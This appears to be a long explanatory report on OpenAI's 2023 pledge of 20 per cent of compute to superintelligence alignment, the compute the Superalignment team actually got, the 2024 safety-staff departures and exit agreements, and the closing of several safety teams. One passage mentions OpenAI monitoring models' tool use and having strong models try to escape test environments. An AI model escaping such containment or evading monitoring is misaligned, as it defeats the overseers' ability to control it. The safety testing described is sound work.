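In July 2023 OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence, a far larger commitment than its grants to outsiders. The sentence can be read in several ways, and the largest amount of compute it could mean is about forty times the smallest. Within a year, people who knew the Superalignment team's work said it had never received anything close to 20%.

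### Why the team wanted compute

Leike told Filan that one of the team's main bets was on "turning compute into alignment". For example, a model that criticizes another model's answers could write many comments, and the researchers could keep the best one. This takes more compute but gives human judges better help. With enough chips, the team could also run an automated interpretability tool on all of OpenAI's biggest model, or many copies of the automated alignment researcher it hoped to build. Leike saw the pledge as an assurance that the compute would be available if these ideas worked.

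Filan asked why OpenAI had chosen 20 per cent instead of 5 or 80. Leike said the company wanted a number large enough to show that it was serious, but that with a much larger one, people would have doubted that OpenAI could keep the promise and still train frontier models. He called the pledge the "largest single investment in alignment" so far, and thought it might exceed all the others combined.

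Nobody outside the companies could check that claim. Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not appear to have promised a fixed share of their compute to safety, in 2023 or later. The lack of a pledge is weak evidence of how much compute either company gave its safety researchers, since a company can allocate it without an announcement.

A sceptical listener to Wiblin's podcast asked whether OpenAI was increasing its investment in capabilities by much more than its investment in alignment. Leike replied that the right comparison was with earlier spending on alignment, which he said the pledge would increase by well over a factor of three. This did not answer the question, because a safety team's compute can grow several times over while its share of the company's compute falls. The same is true of its headcount.

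Leike also said that none of the team's methods was ready to run at scale. He told Filan that the team might need much less than the promised amount, or much more, and that it still had to work out how to use the compute wisely. So the team probably could not have made good use of a fifth of OpenAI's chips in the summer of 2023.

### What the sentence could mean

"Secured to date" most naturally means the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Leike told both interviewers that this included everything OpenAI could already use or had ordered. When Filan asked whether the team would keep the same proportion as OpenAI acquired more, Leike said it depended on how things went, and that if the team needed more, it would "have to go back and ask". His answer fits a share of a fixed amount much better than a share of a growing one, because a team entitled to a fifth of every new purchase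 would not have to ask.

Press accounts differed from the start on whether the 20 per cent applied only to computing power OpenAI had already secured. The Decoder wrote of 20 per cent of "today's secured computing power", which is a fixed base. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and described the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could easily be read as including future purchases. Shapira, in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, wrote of 20 per cent of the company's compute resources without specifying which. Leike also left out the base when he posted, according to AIwire, that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

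Even with a fixed base, it was unclear how much compute the team would receive each year. A source told Kahn that OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the 20 per cent. The team did not know whether to expect 20 per cent in each of the four years or 5 per cent a year, for a total of 20. OpenAI could also have supplied 1 or 2 per cent a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

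These differences become very large when a company is growing quickly. Suppose OpenAI's capacity is 1 unit in the first year and triples every year after that, giving 1, 3, 9 and 27 units, or 40 over four years. Using 20 per cent of the first year's capacity every year comes to 0.8 units, which is 2 per cent of the four-year total. Using 5 per cent of the first year's capacity every year comes to 0.2 units, or 0.5 per cent of the total.

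| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's capacity | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the original base every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5% of the original base every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1% of the original base for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

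The last row shows that the longer OpenAI waits, the smaller the share of its compute it needs to keep the promise. In the first year, 17 per cent of the base would take up 17 per cent of all OpenAI's compute. By the fourth year, the same amount would take up 0.6 per cent.

The purchase orders make the base larger than the capacity OpenAI was already using, but the announcement did not say how large they were. If they came to twice the existing capacity, the base would be 3 units, and all the fixed-base shares in the table would triple. A constant fifth would then be 6 per cent of the four-year total and 60 per cent of the first year's capacity. OpenAI could hardly have supplied that much before the new chips arrived.

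### OpenAI's growth since the pledge

OpenAI's compute tripled in 2024 and grew by a factor of about 3.2 in 2025, measured by the electrical power it draws. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Sarah Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025. The pledge runs until July 2027, so these figures cover only part of the period, and the last step in the table is an extrapolation.

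*AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's computing capacity, treats Friar's numbers as year-end figures and allows for rounding of plus or minus 0.05 gigawatts. Rounding makes little difference to the 2025 figure but a lot to the 2023 figure. With that allowance, capacity in 2023 could have been anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25 gigawatts, and it could have grown by a factor of 2.2 to 4.3 in 2024.

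A fifth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2023 was 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 per cent of its capacity at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2025 capacity would have been 0.38 gigawatts. The end-of-2023 figure only approximates the promise's actual base, since OpenAI probably had less capacity running in July of that year but had more on order.

Growth in electrical power also understates growth in computing power, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing power, including these improvements, grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, a constant fifth of the original capacity would be 5 per cent of total capacity in the second year, 1.25 per cent in the third and 0.3 per cent in the fourth. Over all four years, it would be about 0.9 per cent of the total, less than half the share if capacity tripled each year.

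Friar's figures also give a rough idea of what the pledge would have cost. She called compute "the scarcest resource in AI" and wrote that OpenAI would have gained customers and revenue faster with more of it. Its annualized revenue was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, or about $10 billion per gigawatt each year. At that rate, 0.04 gigawatts corresponds to about $400 million of revenue a year, and 0.38 gigawatts to nearly $4 billion. The estimate is crude, since OpenAI uses much of its compute for research and doesn't sell it. Still, on either reading, other parts of the company badly wanted the chips promised to alignment.

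### How OpenAI allotted the compute

The pledge did not give Superalignment a separate stock of chips. Kahn reported in May 2024 that the team got its compute through OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could request extra chips for new projects, called "flex" compute, but senior managers routinely rejected Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

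Six sources familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never gave the team anything near 20 per cent of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. One said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, though the team did publish some research, including the weak-to-strong experiments.

The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their vested shares in OpenAI or both. Researchers nearly always want more chips, and Kahn's article includes no internal budget showing how much the team asked for or received. But Leike made a similar complaint under his own name when he resigned that month, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

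The sources disagreed about when the team's problems getting compute began. Five said access got worse after the failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, when the team lost Sutskever. According to the sources, he had been the only member with enough influence inside OpenAI to argue successfully for the team's share. The sixth source said the problems had existed from the beginning.

These accounts are partly compatible, because a shortage can exist from the start and then get worse. But if the shortage began only in November, OpenAI may have intended to keep its promise until the team lost its advocate, whereas a shortage from July would mean the company announced a very large commitment without budgeting for it. In both accounts, the team had to bargain for compute every quarter, and the public pledge did not help it much.

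Kahn's reporting does not prove that OpenAI broke the literal promise. The company could have planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year and very little in the first, though nobody seems to have shown the team such a plan. The team was not ready to use a full fifth, but it already wanted more than it was getting. Leike had told Wiblin he was "pretty confident" of getting more than the promised 20 per cent if the team had a good plan for using it, but its managers turned down requests for extra chips while the team was still far below that amount.

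### The figure of 1 to 2 per cent

In 2026 the technology newsletter Tech Brew, summarizing a New Yorker investigation of OpenAI, reported that Superalignment had received only about 1 to 2 per cent of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. Tech Brew does not say who supplied the figure and prints no response to it from OpenAI. The figure is more specific than what Kahn's sources had said two years earlier and agrees with it, but the two reports may share some sources.

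It is also unclear what the percentage refers to. OpenAI's capacity was growing throughout the team's ten months, so 2 per cent of the chips in use in spring 2024 was more than 2 per cent of the July 2023 base. If capacity had doubled by then, the 2 per cent would equal 4 per cent of that base, which is a fifth of what the team would have received under a constant 20 per cent and slightly less than it would have received at 5 per cent a year.

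The age of the hardware could lower the real share further. If each old chip did a third as much work as OpenAI's average chip, 2 per cent of the chips would provide less than 1 per cent of the computing power.

The range matches one of the schedules that Kahn's source had mentioned, with 1 or 2 per cent for the first three years. The source offered it as an example of how loosely OpenAI could interpret its promise, and did not say that the company had adopted it.

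### The senators' question and OpenAI's reply

On 22 July 2024, two months after OpenAI dissolved the team, five US senators wrote to Altman about the company's safety and employment practices (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 per cent of its computing resources to "research on AI safety". They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, what percentage it was dedicating to such research.

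The senators cited the Superalignment announcement but left out "secured to date", which made the promise sound larger. They also replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety, which made the promise easier to keep.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* paraphrased his answer as a promise to keep allocating 20 per cent of computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. Kwon's letter more specifically referred to resources that OpenAI "had secured" by the time of the pledge. He added that the company had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across OpenAI, not just one team. Altman posted the next day that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of "the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company", as NDTV quoted him. Neither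 man said how much compute OpenAI had already used.

The 2023 announcement partly supports them. In it, OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute, from developing methods to putting them into use. Leike, who had no obvious reason to play down his team's claim, told Wiblin that the compute was "not necessarily for this particular team". He imagined that his researchers might develop a method and that another group, one good at running things at scale, would use much of the compute to apply it. OpenAI could therefore have spent some of the promised compute elsewhere without breaking its word.

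The announcement does not support the much broader claim that the compute was for safety work in general. Its summary introduced the new team and promised the compute "to this effort" in the same sentence, and a fuller version of the promise later in the post named the problem as superintelligence alignment. OpenAI also wrote that the team's work was "in addition to" its existing work on the safety of current models and on risks such as misuse, bias and disinformation. By Leike's account, the compute was still for the same problem, though divided differently between teams.

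OpenAI promised the computing power in 2023 for a narrow kind of research, but when it defended the promise in 2024, it described a broader category of work. Under the later wording, the company could count the chips that run its abuse filters, and perhaps some of the training that makes ChatGPT follow instructions. It could then meet the pledge without spending anything on the problem for which it had announced the money and the team. Kwon and Altman did not say which work they were counting.

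### The missing accounts

OpenAI does not appear to have published any account of how it has used the promised 20 per cent since then. A useful account would include how much compute the company had secured by July 2023, which kinds of work count towards the promise and how much compute was spent on them each year. Friar's capacity figures suggest that OpenAI has at least the compute totals it would need.

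OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety work that probably uses a lot of compute. The company monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools, and it has teams of its strongest models try to escape their secure test environments. Both would count as "safety efforts across the entire company". Only part of this work would clearly count as research on superintelligence alignment, the purpose OpenAI gave in 2023.

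The four years end in July 2027. If capacity keeps tripling as in the table, OpenAI could still supply all four years' worth of computing power, at a fifth of the original base per year, by using about 3 per cent of its capacity in the final year alone.

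## The departures from OpenAI in 2024

Most of Kahn's sources said that Superalignment had even more trouble getting compute after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and the company took him back. Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who resigned in April 2024, said of those events that "there was no turning back after that". By the end of 2024, both leaders of Superalignment had left, along with many researchers who worked on the risks of highly capable AI.

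### The board crisis of November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president, worked there, while Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were independent directors. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors fired Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They publicly explained that they had fired Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

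Fuller explanations came out in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a cofounder of OpenAI, who accused Altman of abandoning its non-profit mission. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that one of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for evidence about Altman (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of "pitting his execs against one another". He believed the board should fire Altman. He sent the memo only to the independent directors because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard about them.

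Part of the memo dealt with safety procedures. Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about what Jason Kwon thought of the Deployment Safety Board, the internal body that reviewed models before release. The accusation concerned GPT-4 Turbo. But Sutskever's evidence came from Murati, he never asked Kwon, and he testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also said the process of removing Altman was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience.

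Toner told the jury in 2026 that there had been no single cause. She described a pattern in Altman's behaviour related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Murati, whose screenshots filled much of the memo, testified that Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy.

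According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims on that ground, so the trial did not settle who was right.

The testimony suggests that the directors acted mainly because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of any particular dangerous model. In a letter to Altman, the Office of Senator Warren (2024) cited press reports that the directors also worried about selling new technology before anyone understood its consequences. The concerns are connected because a board can't oversee safety if it doesn't believe what the chief executive tells it.

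OpenAI's other executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever disagreed and signed a letter supporting Altman's return. He later said he did so to save the company. Altman was chief executive again within a week and rejoined the board in March 2024. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

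Kokotajlo saw the change as the removal of the three directors who cared most about AGI safety. He thought Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power" since then, though he admitted he could not see what was happening behind the scenes. Staff who thought the company was being careless now had fewer sympathetic directors above Altman to tell.

### Who left and where they went

Kokotajlo resigned in April. Two members of the Superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, left the same month after OpenAI reportedly dismissed them over alleged leaks. Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly* lists both among the departures that led to the team's end.

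Sutskever and Leike left on Tuesday 14 May, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. That Friday, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved their team. In August, Goldman named eight more people who had left since: OpenAI cofounder John Schulman, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu.

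Other senior staff left in the autumn. Murati resigned in September. Miles Brundage and Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AGI readiness, left in October and November respectively. Lilian Weng, who had led Safety Systems before becoming vice-president of research and safety, also left in November.

| 2024 | Who | Work at OpenAI | Next, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research | AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit |
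| April | Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov | Superalignment | Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm |
| May | Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-leader of Superalignment | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| May | Jan Leike | Head of alignment, co-leader of Superalignment | Anthropic |
| May | Gretchen Krueger | Policy research | – |
| By August | Kirchner, Burns, Wu, Uesato, Bills, Burda | AGI safety | Anthropic for at least Kirchner and Uesato |
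| By August | Todor Markov | AGI safety | Anthropic |
| August | John Schulman | Cofounder, alignment research | Anthropic |
| September | Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | Founded Thinking Machines Lab |
| October–November | Miles Brundage, Rosie Campbell | AGI readiness | Brundage: independent policy research |
| November | Lilian Weng | Research and safety | Thinking Machines Lab |

Leike, Schulman and Wu, who published OpenAI's approach to alignment research in 2022, had all left the company by the end of August 2024. The Superalignment team's paper "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" had twelve authors, and seven of them had left by the same date, less than nine months after it came out.

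Not everyone in the table was a safety researcher. Murati was responsible for all of OpenAI's technology and had been involved in the decisions to refuse Superalignment extra compute. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) included her in a string of resignations, many of them "explicitly or likely related" to the company's changing attitude to safety. In Murati's case that link is a guess, and the reason she gave was that she wanted time for her own exploration.

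### Kokotajlo's count

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. He described the departures during 2024 as slow, steady and uncoordinated, with "people sort of individually giving up".

The figure is one former employee's estimate, made four months after he resigned, and he rounded both numbers. If the original group had 28 to 32 members and 15 to 17 remained, the loss was between 39 and 53 per cent. OpenAI sent Goldman a statement about its safety record that included no headcount.

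The departures are easier to confirm than the size of the original group. The table has 14 names up to August, but it is incomplete, and Kokotajlo may have counted slightly different people. Nobody has published the names of the 30. Kahn reported that Superalignment had about 25 members when it closed, so a total of 30 is plausible if a few people elsewhere in the company did similar work.

Kokotajlo counted only the people who were already there, not anyone OpenAI had hired since. If the company had replaced all 14 who left, it would still have had 30 AGI safety staff, although with much less experience of its models.

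Kokotajlo said that some members of Superalignment had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, but it is unclear whether he counted all of them among the 16. The 47 per cent is therefore a better measure of how many people left an existing group than of how much safety work OpenAI was doing by August.

Staff also leave companies for reasons unrelated to safety, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a company-wide turnover rate for 2024. A group of 30 would lose about three people in eight months at an annual turnover rate of 15 per cent, and about six at 30 per cent. Kokotajlo's figure of 14 is more than twice the higher estimate, so ordinary turnover probably doesn't explain the whole loss. But after two leaders resigned and their team closed, some of the others would probably have looked for new jobs even if they had no complaint about the company.

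### The reasons they gave

Leike gave the clearest public criticism. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported the posts in which he explained his resignation on 17 May. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time before they "reached a breaking point". He also complained about the shortage of compute. He urged the remaining employees to change the company's culture, which suggests he thought change was still possible.

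Changes in OpenAI's staff fit his account of its priorities. Fortune (2024) observed that month that many newcomers had backgrounds in product, sales and marketing, unlike the researchers who had joined when OpenAI was a non-commercial laboratory. This is weak evidence about safety, since any company with a successful product needs people to sell it. Meyer gives a more direct example, reporting that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released the day before Leike resigned.

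Others who left had lost trust in Altman himself. In a sworn declaration for Musk's lawsuit, Markov called him "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about what he knew of the company's exit agreements. Markov had come to see OpenAI's Charter as a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic staff. Goldman (2025) noted in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* that Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor. But much of his savings was still in OpenAI shares, so he stood to lose money if Musk won.

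Eleven other former employees, including Kokotajlo, Krueger, Wu and Hilton, joined Markov in asking the court to hear their views. Most of them had worked on safety or policy. In their brief, they accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit roots. Their objection to the restructuring does not show that all twelve resigned over safety, because they may have left for other reasons.

Krueger wrote that she shared Leike's worries and that OpenAI also needed to improve its decision-making, accountability, transparency, documentation and enforcement of its own policies, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*.

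Kokotajlo and Brundage both mentioned limits on what they could publish. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI, and thought the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. A similar dispute had already reached the board in 2023, when Altman criticized Toner for co-writing a paper that praised Anthropic and implicitly criticized OpenAI. Sutskever testified that the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and that he had at one point supported removing Toner.

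OpenAI responded to these complaints generally rather than one by one. Altman wrote that he was sad about Leike's departure and that OpenAI still had more to do. In August a spokesperson told Goldman that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and considered rigorous debate about the risks crucial. Neither said in reply whether safety researchers had lost influence.

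Several of those who left made no such criticism. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Schulman said that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. Weng wrote that after almost seven years she was ready for something new. Suchir Balaji, a researcher who left in August, objected to OpenAI's use of copyrighted data and had decided that chatbots did society more harm than good.

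These people also had attractive alternatives. Sutskever and Murati could raise money for companies of their own, and Anthropic offered alignment researchers similar work alongside former colleagues. A researcher might have gone there for better pay, or to rejoin Leike, without thinking that OpenAI was reckless. But Anthropic had existed since 2021, so its appeal alone doesn't explain why so many people moved in 2024.

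Goldman did not quote any of the eight researchers she named in August, and Kokotajlo said that he could not speak for all of them. There is strong evidence that some people left because they distrusted OpenAI's leaders or its priorities, since they said so, and Markov did so under oath. There is much less evidence about what most of the others thought.

### The exit agreements

One reason for the lack of evidence is that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to promise never to criticize it. On 17 May 2024, the same day as Leike's posts, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox (quoted in Willison, 2024) that the company's exit agreement banned former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which Piper thought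 was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

Kokotajlo had refused to sign, which helped make the practice public. Most people had known almost nothing about it, because those who signed could not warn colleagues who would later face the same choice.

Altman replied on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so even if people declined to sign. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement, in which he said he was embarrassed and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

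Documents that Vox obtained a few days later made this harder to believe. According to Gizmodo's summary, Altman, Kwon and Diane Yoon, a former vice-president, had signed papers containing provisions for taking back equity. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the restrictive agreement itself. Some departing employees had only a week to decide. Altman may not have read or remembered every clause he signed, so he may have been telling the truth. But he had approved the provisions that made the threat possible, and Markov later cited this episode as his reason for doubting Altman on other subjects.

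Altman and other executives answered employees' questions about the agreement at a meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI sent former staff a memo, which NBC Los Angeles reported said the company had not cancelled any vested shares and promised it never would, whether or not people had signed. OpenAI also said it would not enforce the old non-disparagement clauses (promises not to criticize the company) and would remove them from its standard exit papers. It apologized for changing the language so late.

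The release did not cover mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticize the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of former staff. Outsiders did not know who had mutual agreements. Senior people were the most likely to have negotiated them and would also have known the most about the company's decisions.

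Former employees also had reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI after May, because a promise not to cancel their shares was worth less if they could not sell them. The shares did not trade on a public market, so people could usually sell them only in sales that the company arranged. Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened to deny an employee access to these sales when the employee objected to losing equity.

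In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the agreements had broken federal law. According to the letter from Warren's office, they alleged that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that its non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC. They also alleged that staff had to give up the payments Congress had created to reward whistleblowers. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, asked OpenAI for the revised agreements and for the number of employees who had requested permission to contact the authorities. Neither letter contains a finding that OpenAI broke the law.

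OpenAI told a group of senators on 31 July that it had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees, whereas its May statement had made an exception for mutual agreements. It also said it had sent staff a second notice in July and had run an anonymous "Integrity Line" since March for concerns about safety or the law.

A polite farewell from early 2024 is poor evidence that the person was content, because an honest complaint could have cost them a lot of money. Sutskever spoke kindly of OpenAI during this period, but was much harsher about Altman in his later testimony about the 2023 memo. Leike criticized the company six days before the memo releasing former staff, so he may have taken a financial risk by speaking. After May, people were freer to complain, but those with the strongest objections were the most likely to do so, and their statements may not represent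 the people who left quietly.

### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of its thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at Anthropic. Six of the OpenAI signatories were anonymous, including all four who still worked at the company. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

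The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have financial reasons to keep it private. Employees could tell the public, but confidentiality agreements stop them. Laws that protect whistleblowers give little help, because they mostly cover illegal acts, and no law yet regulates many of the dangers that worried the signatories. They asked companies to accept four principles:

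1. The company will not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested benefits.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
3. It will let staff raise such concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

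The fourth principle is the most contentious, since a company could reasonably fear leaks of valuable research. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous channel, once one exists, and should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They did not say who would decide whether a channel was adequate or had failed.

OpenAI had already conceded part of the first principle in May. Its Integrity Line partly met the second, but a company hotline does not give employees an independent route to regulators and outside experts. Warren's office asked how many reports the line had received and how many had reached the board.

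The signatories made no specific accusation against OpenAI. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the charges thin and suggested that the confidentiality agreements might be the reason. In press coverage of the letter, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, but according to a later letter from Warren's office, it then reversed its position and admitted that it had tested the model in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it.

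## How OpenAI dissolved and reassigned its safety teams

OpenAI closed three named safety teams in less than two years: Superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness that October and Mission Alignment by early 2026. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had also broken up Preparedness, which OpenAI denied. OpenAI moved people from each team to other parts of the company, so closing a team did not necessarily end its work. The company named a new owner for some of the work but apparently never did for the rest.

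| Team | Active | Members near the end | Who took over the work | No named successor for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | About 25 | OpenAI's research organization | The four-year plan to align superintelligence |
| AGI Readiness | Until October 2024 | Not public | Ronnie Chatterji (economics), various teams (the rest) | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI |
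| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | 7 | Various teams | Promoting OpenAI's mission |
| Preparedness (closure disputed) | From October 2023 | Not public | Separate leaders for each kind of risk, under Saachi Jain | The post of head of Preparedness |

### Superalignment

After Sutskever and Leike resigned, OpenAI said it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its broader research organization. The Information reported in late May 2024 that critics had good reason to doubt the new arrangement, partly because it seemed to give Altman more direct power.

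Some of the research continued. A contributor to the 2024 "Shallow review" pointed to a group called Alignment Science. By July 2026 OpenAI had a head of alignment, Mia Glaese, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). A researcher who moved from Superalignment to another group could therefore have kept studying how weak supervisors train strong models.

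Nobody seems to have taken over the whole programme, which had a four-year deadline and two senior leaders. It also lost its special claim on computing power when OpenAI said the promised 20 per cent was for safety work across the company. By Kokotajlo's count, nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024.

### AGI Readiness and Brundage's reasons for leaving

Miles Brundage announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving after more than six years, and that OpenAI was disbanding the AGI Readiness team he led. He left partly to publish more freely, since the company had placed increasingly tight limits on what he could say in his research. He also thought he would be more convincing from outside, writing that people often dismiss warnings about AI as hype when they come from the industry. He hoped to found or join a nonprofit.

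Brundage argued that AI companies in general do not give safety enough attention by default, because what is good for a company can differ from what is good for society. He thought regulation could narrow that gap. He also argued that companies have trouble proving to their rivals that they are being careful, which gives all of them a reason to cut corners. Altman and others had commented on drafts of the post, so Brundage may have softened it, though he had made similar arguments about the industry for years.

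Brundage also wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab" was ready for AGI, and he didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to disagree. If they did agree, they closed the team responsible for readiness while accepting that the company wasn't ready.

Meyer suggested that Brundage may also have left because his role had narrowed. It had once included methods of safety testing and research on current policy, but by the end he dealt only with a future superhuman AGI. OpenAI had hired more senior people for the rest, including Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane, who took on some of the near-term policy work. The economics group then went to Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist. Meyer thought that losing the group might have finally prompted Brundage to leave, but Brundage did not mention the loss in his post or respond to Meyer's questions before publication.

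Brundage seems to have left on good terms. OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models for his independent research. He had not decided whether to accept, because the support might reduce his independence or appear to.

Chatterji is the only person Brundage named as taking over any of the team's work. The other staff went to various teams that he did not name, so it is hard to know what happened to the team's advice to executives and the board, or to its research on concentrations of power, where a few companies control most of the world's AI capability. A team that builds models or sells products would have little reason to study whether its own company was becoming too powerful.

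### Rosie Campbell's testimony

Rosie Campbell, a former member of the AGI Readiness team, described the team's closure in court on 7 May 2026 as a witness called by Elon Musk's lawyers in his lawsuit against OpenAI. She had joined the company in 2021, when staff commonly discussed AGI and safety. She testified that over time it became "more like a product-focused organization" (*Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, 2026).

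Campbell's account of the team's last weeks is more useful than her general impression of the company, because few other members have described those weeks in public. Piedmont Exedra reported that OpenAI gave the staff a chance to find other jobs inside the company. Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and she left. She said it would be difficult for OpenAI to achieve its mission without that kind of work. For her, reassignment would have meant working on a different subject, but her experience can't show what happened to everyone else on the team.

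Piedmont Exedra reported that Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI was going to dissolve AGI Readiness and disband Superalignment. But news organizations had already reported the end of Superalignment in May of that year. Campbell, or the reporter summarizing her, may have conflated the two events.

Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that OpenAI had probably needed a lot of money. She also acknowledged that it needed computing power to develop commercial products, but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". OpenAI could use her first answer to argue that selling products paid for the research, but that would not explain why a company with more money would need to close a small policy team.

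Five days later OpenAI called as a witness Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who had joined its board in August 2024. He testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, he said that about 200 people worked on safety there, in teams such as Safety Systems, Preparedness, model policy and investigations. This count covers many kinds of safety work, so it is compatible with Campbell's testimony. OpenAI could have hired a hundred people to build safeguards and investigate abuse and still had nobody doing her former job. Kolter also joined three months after Superalignment closed, so he had never seen that team at work.

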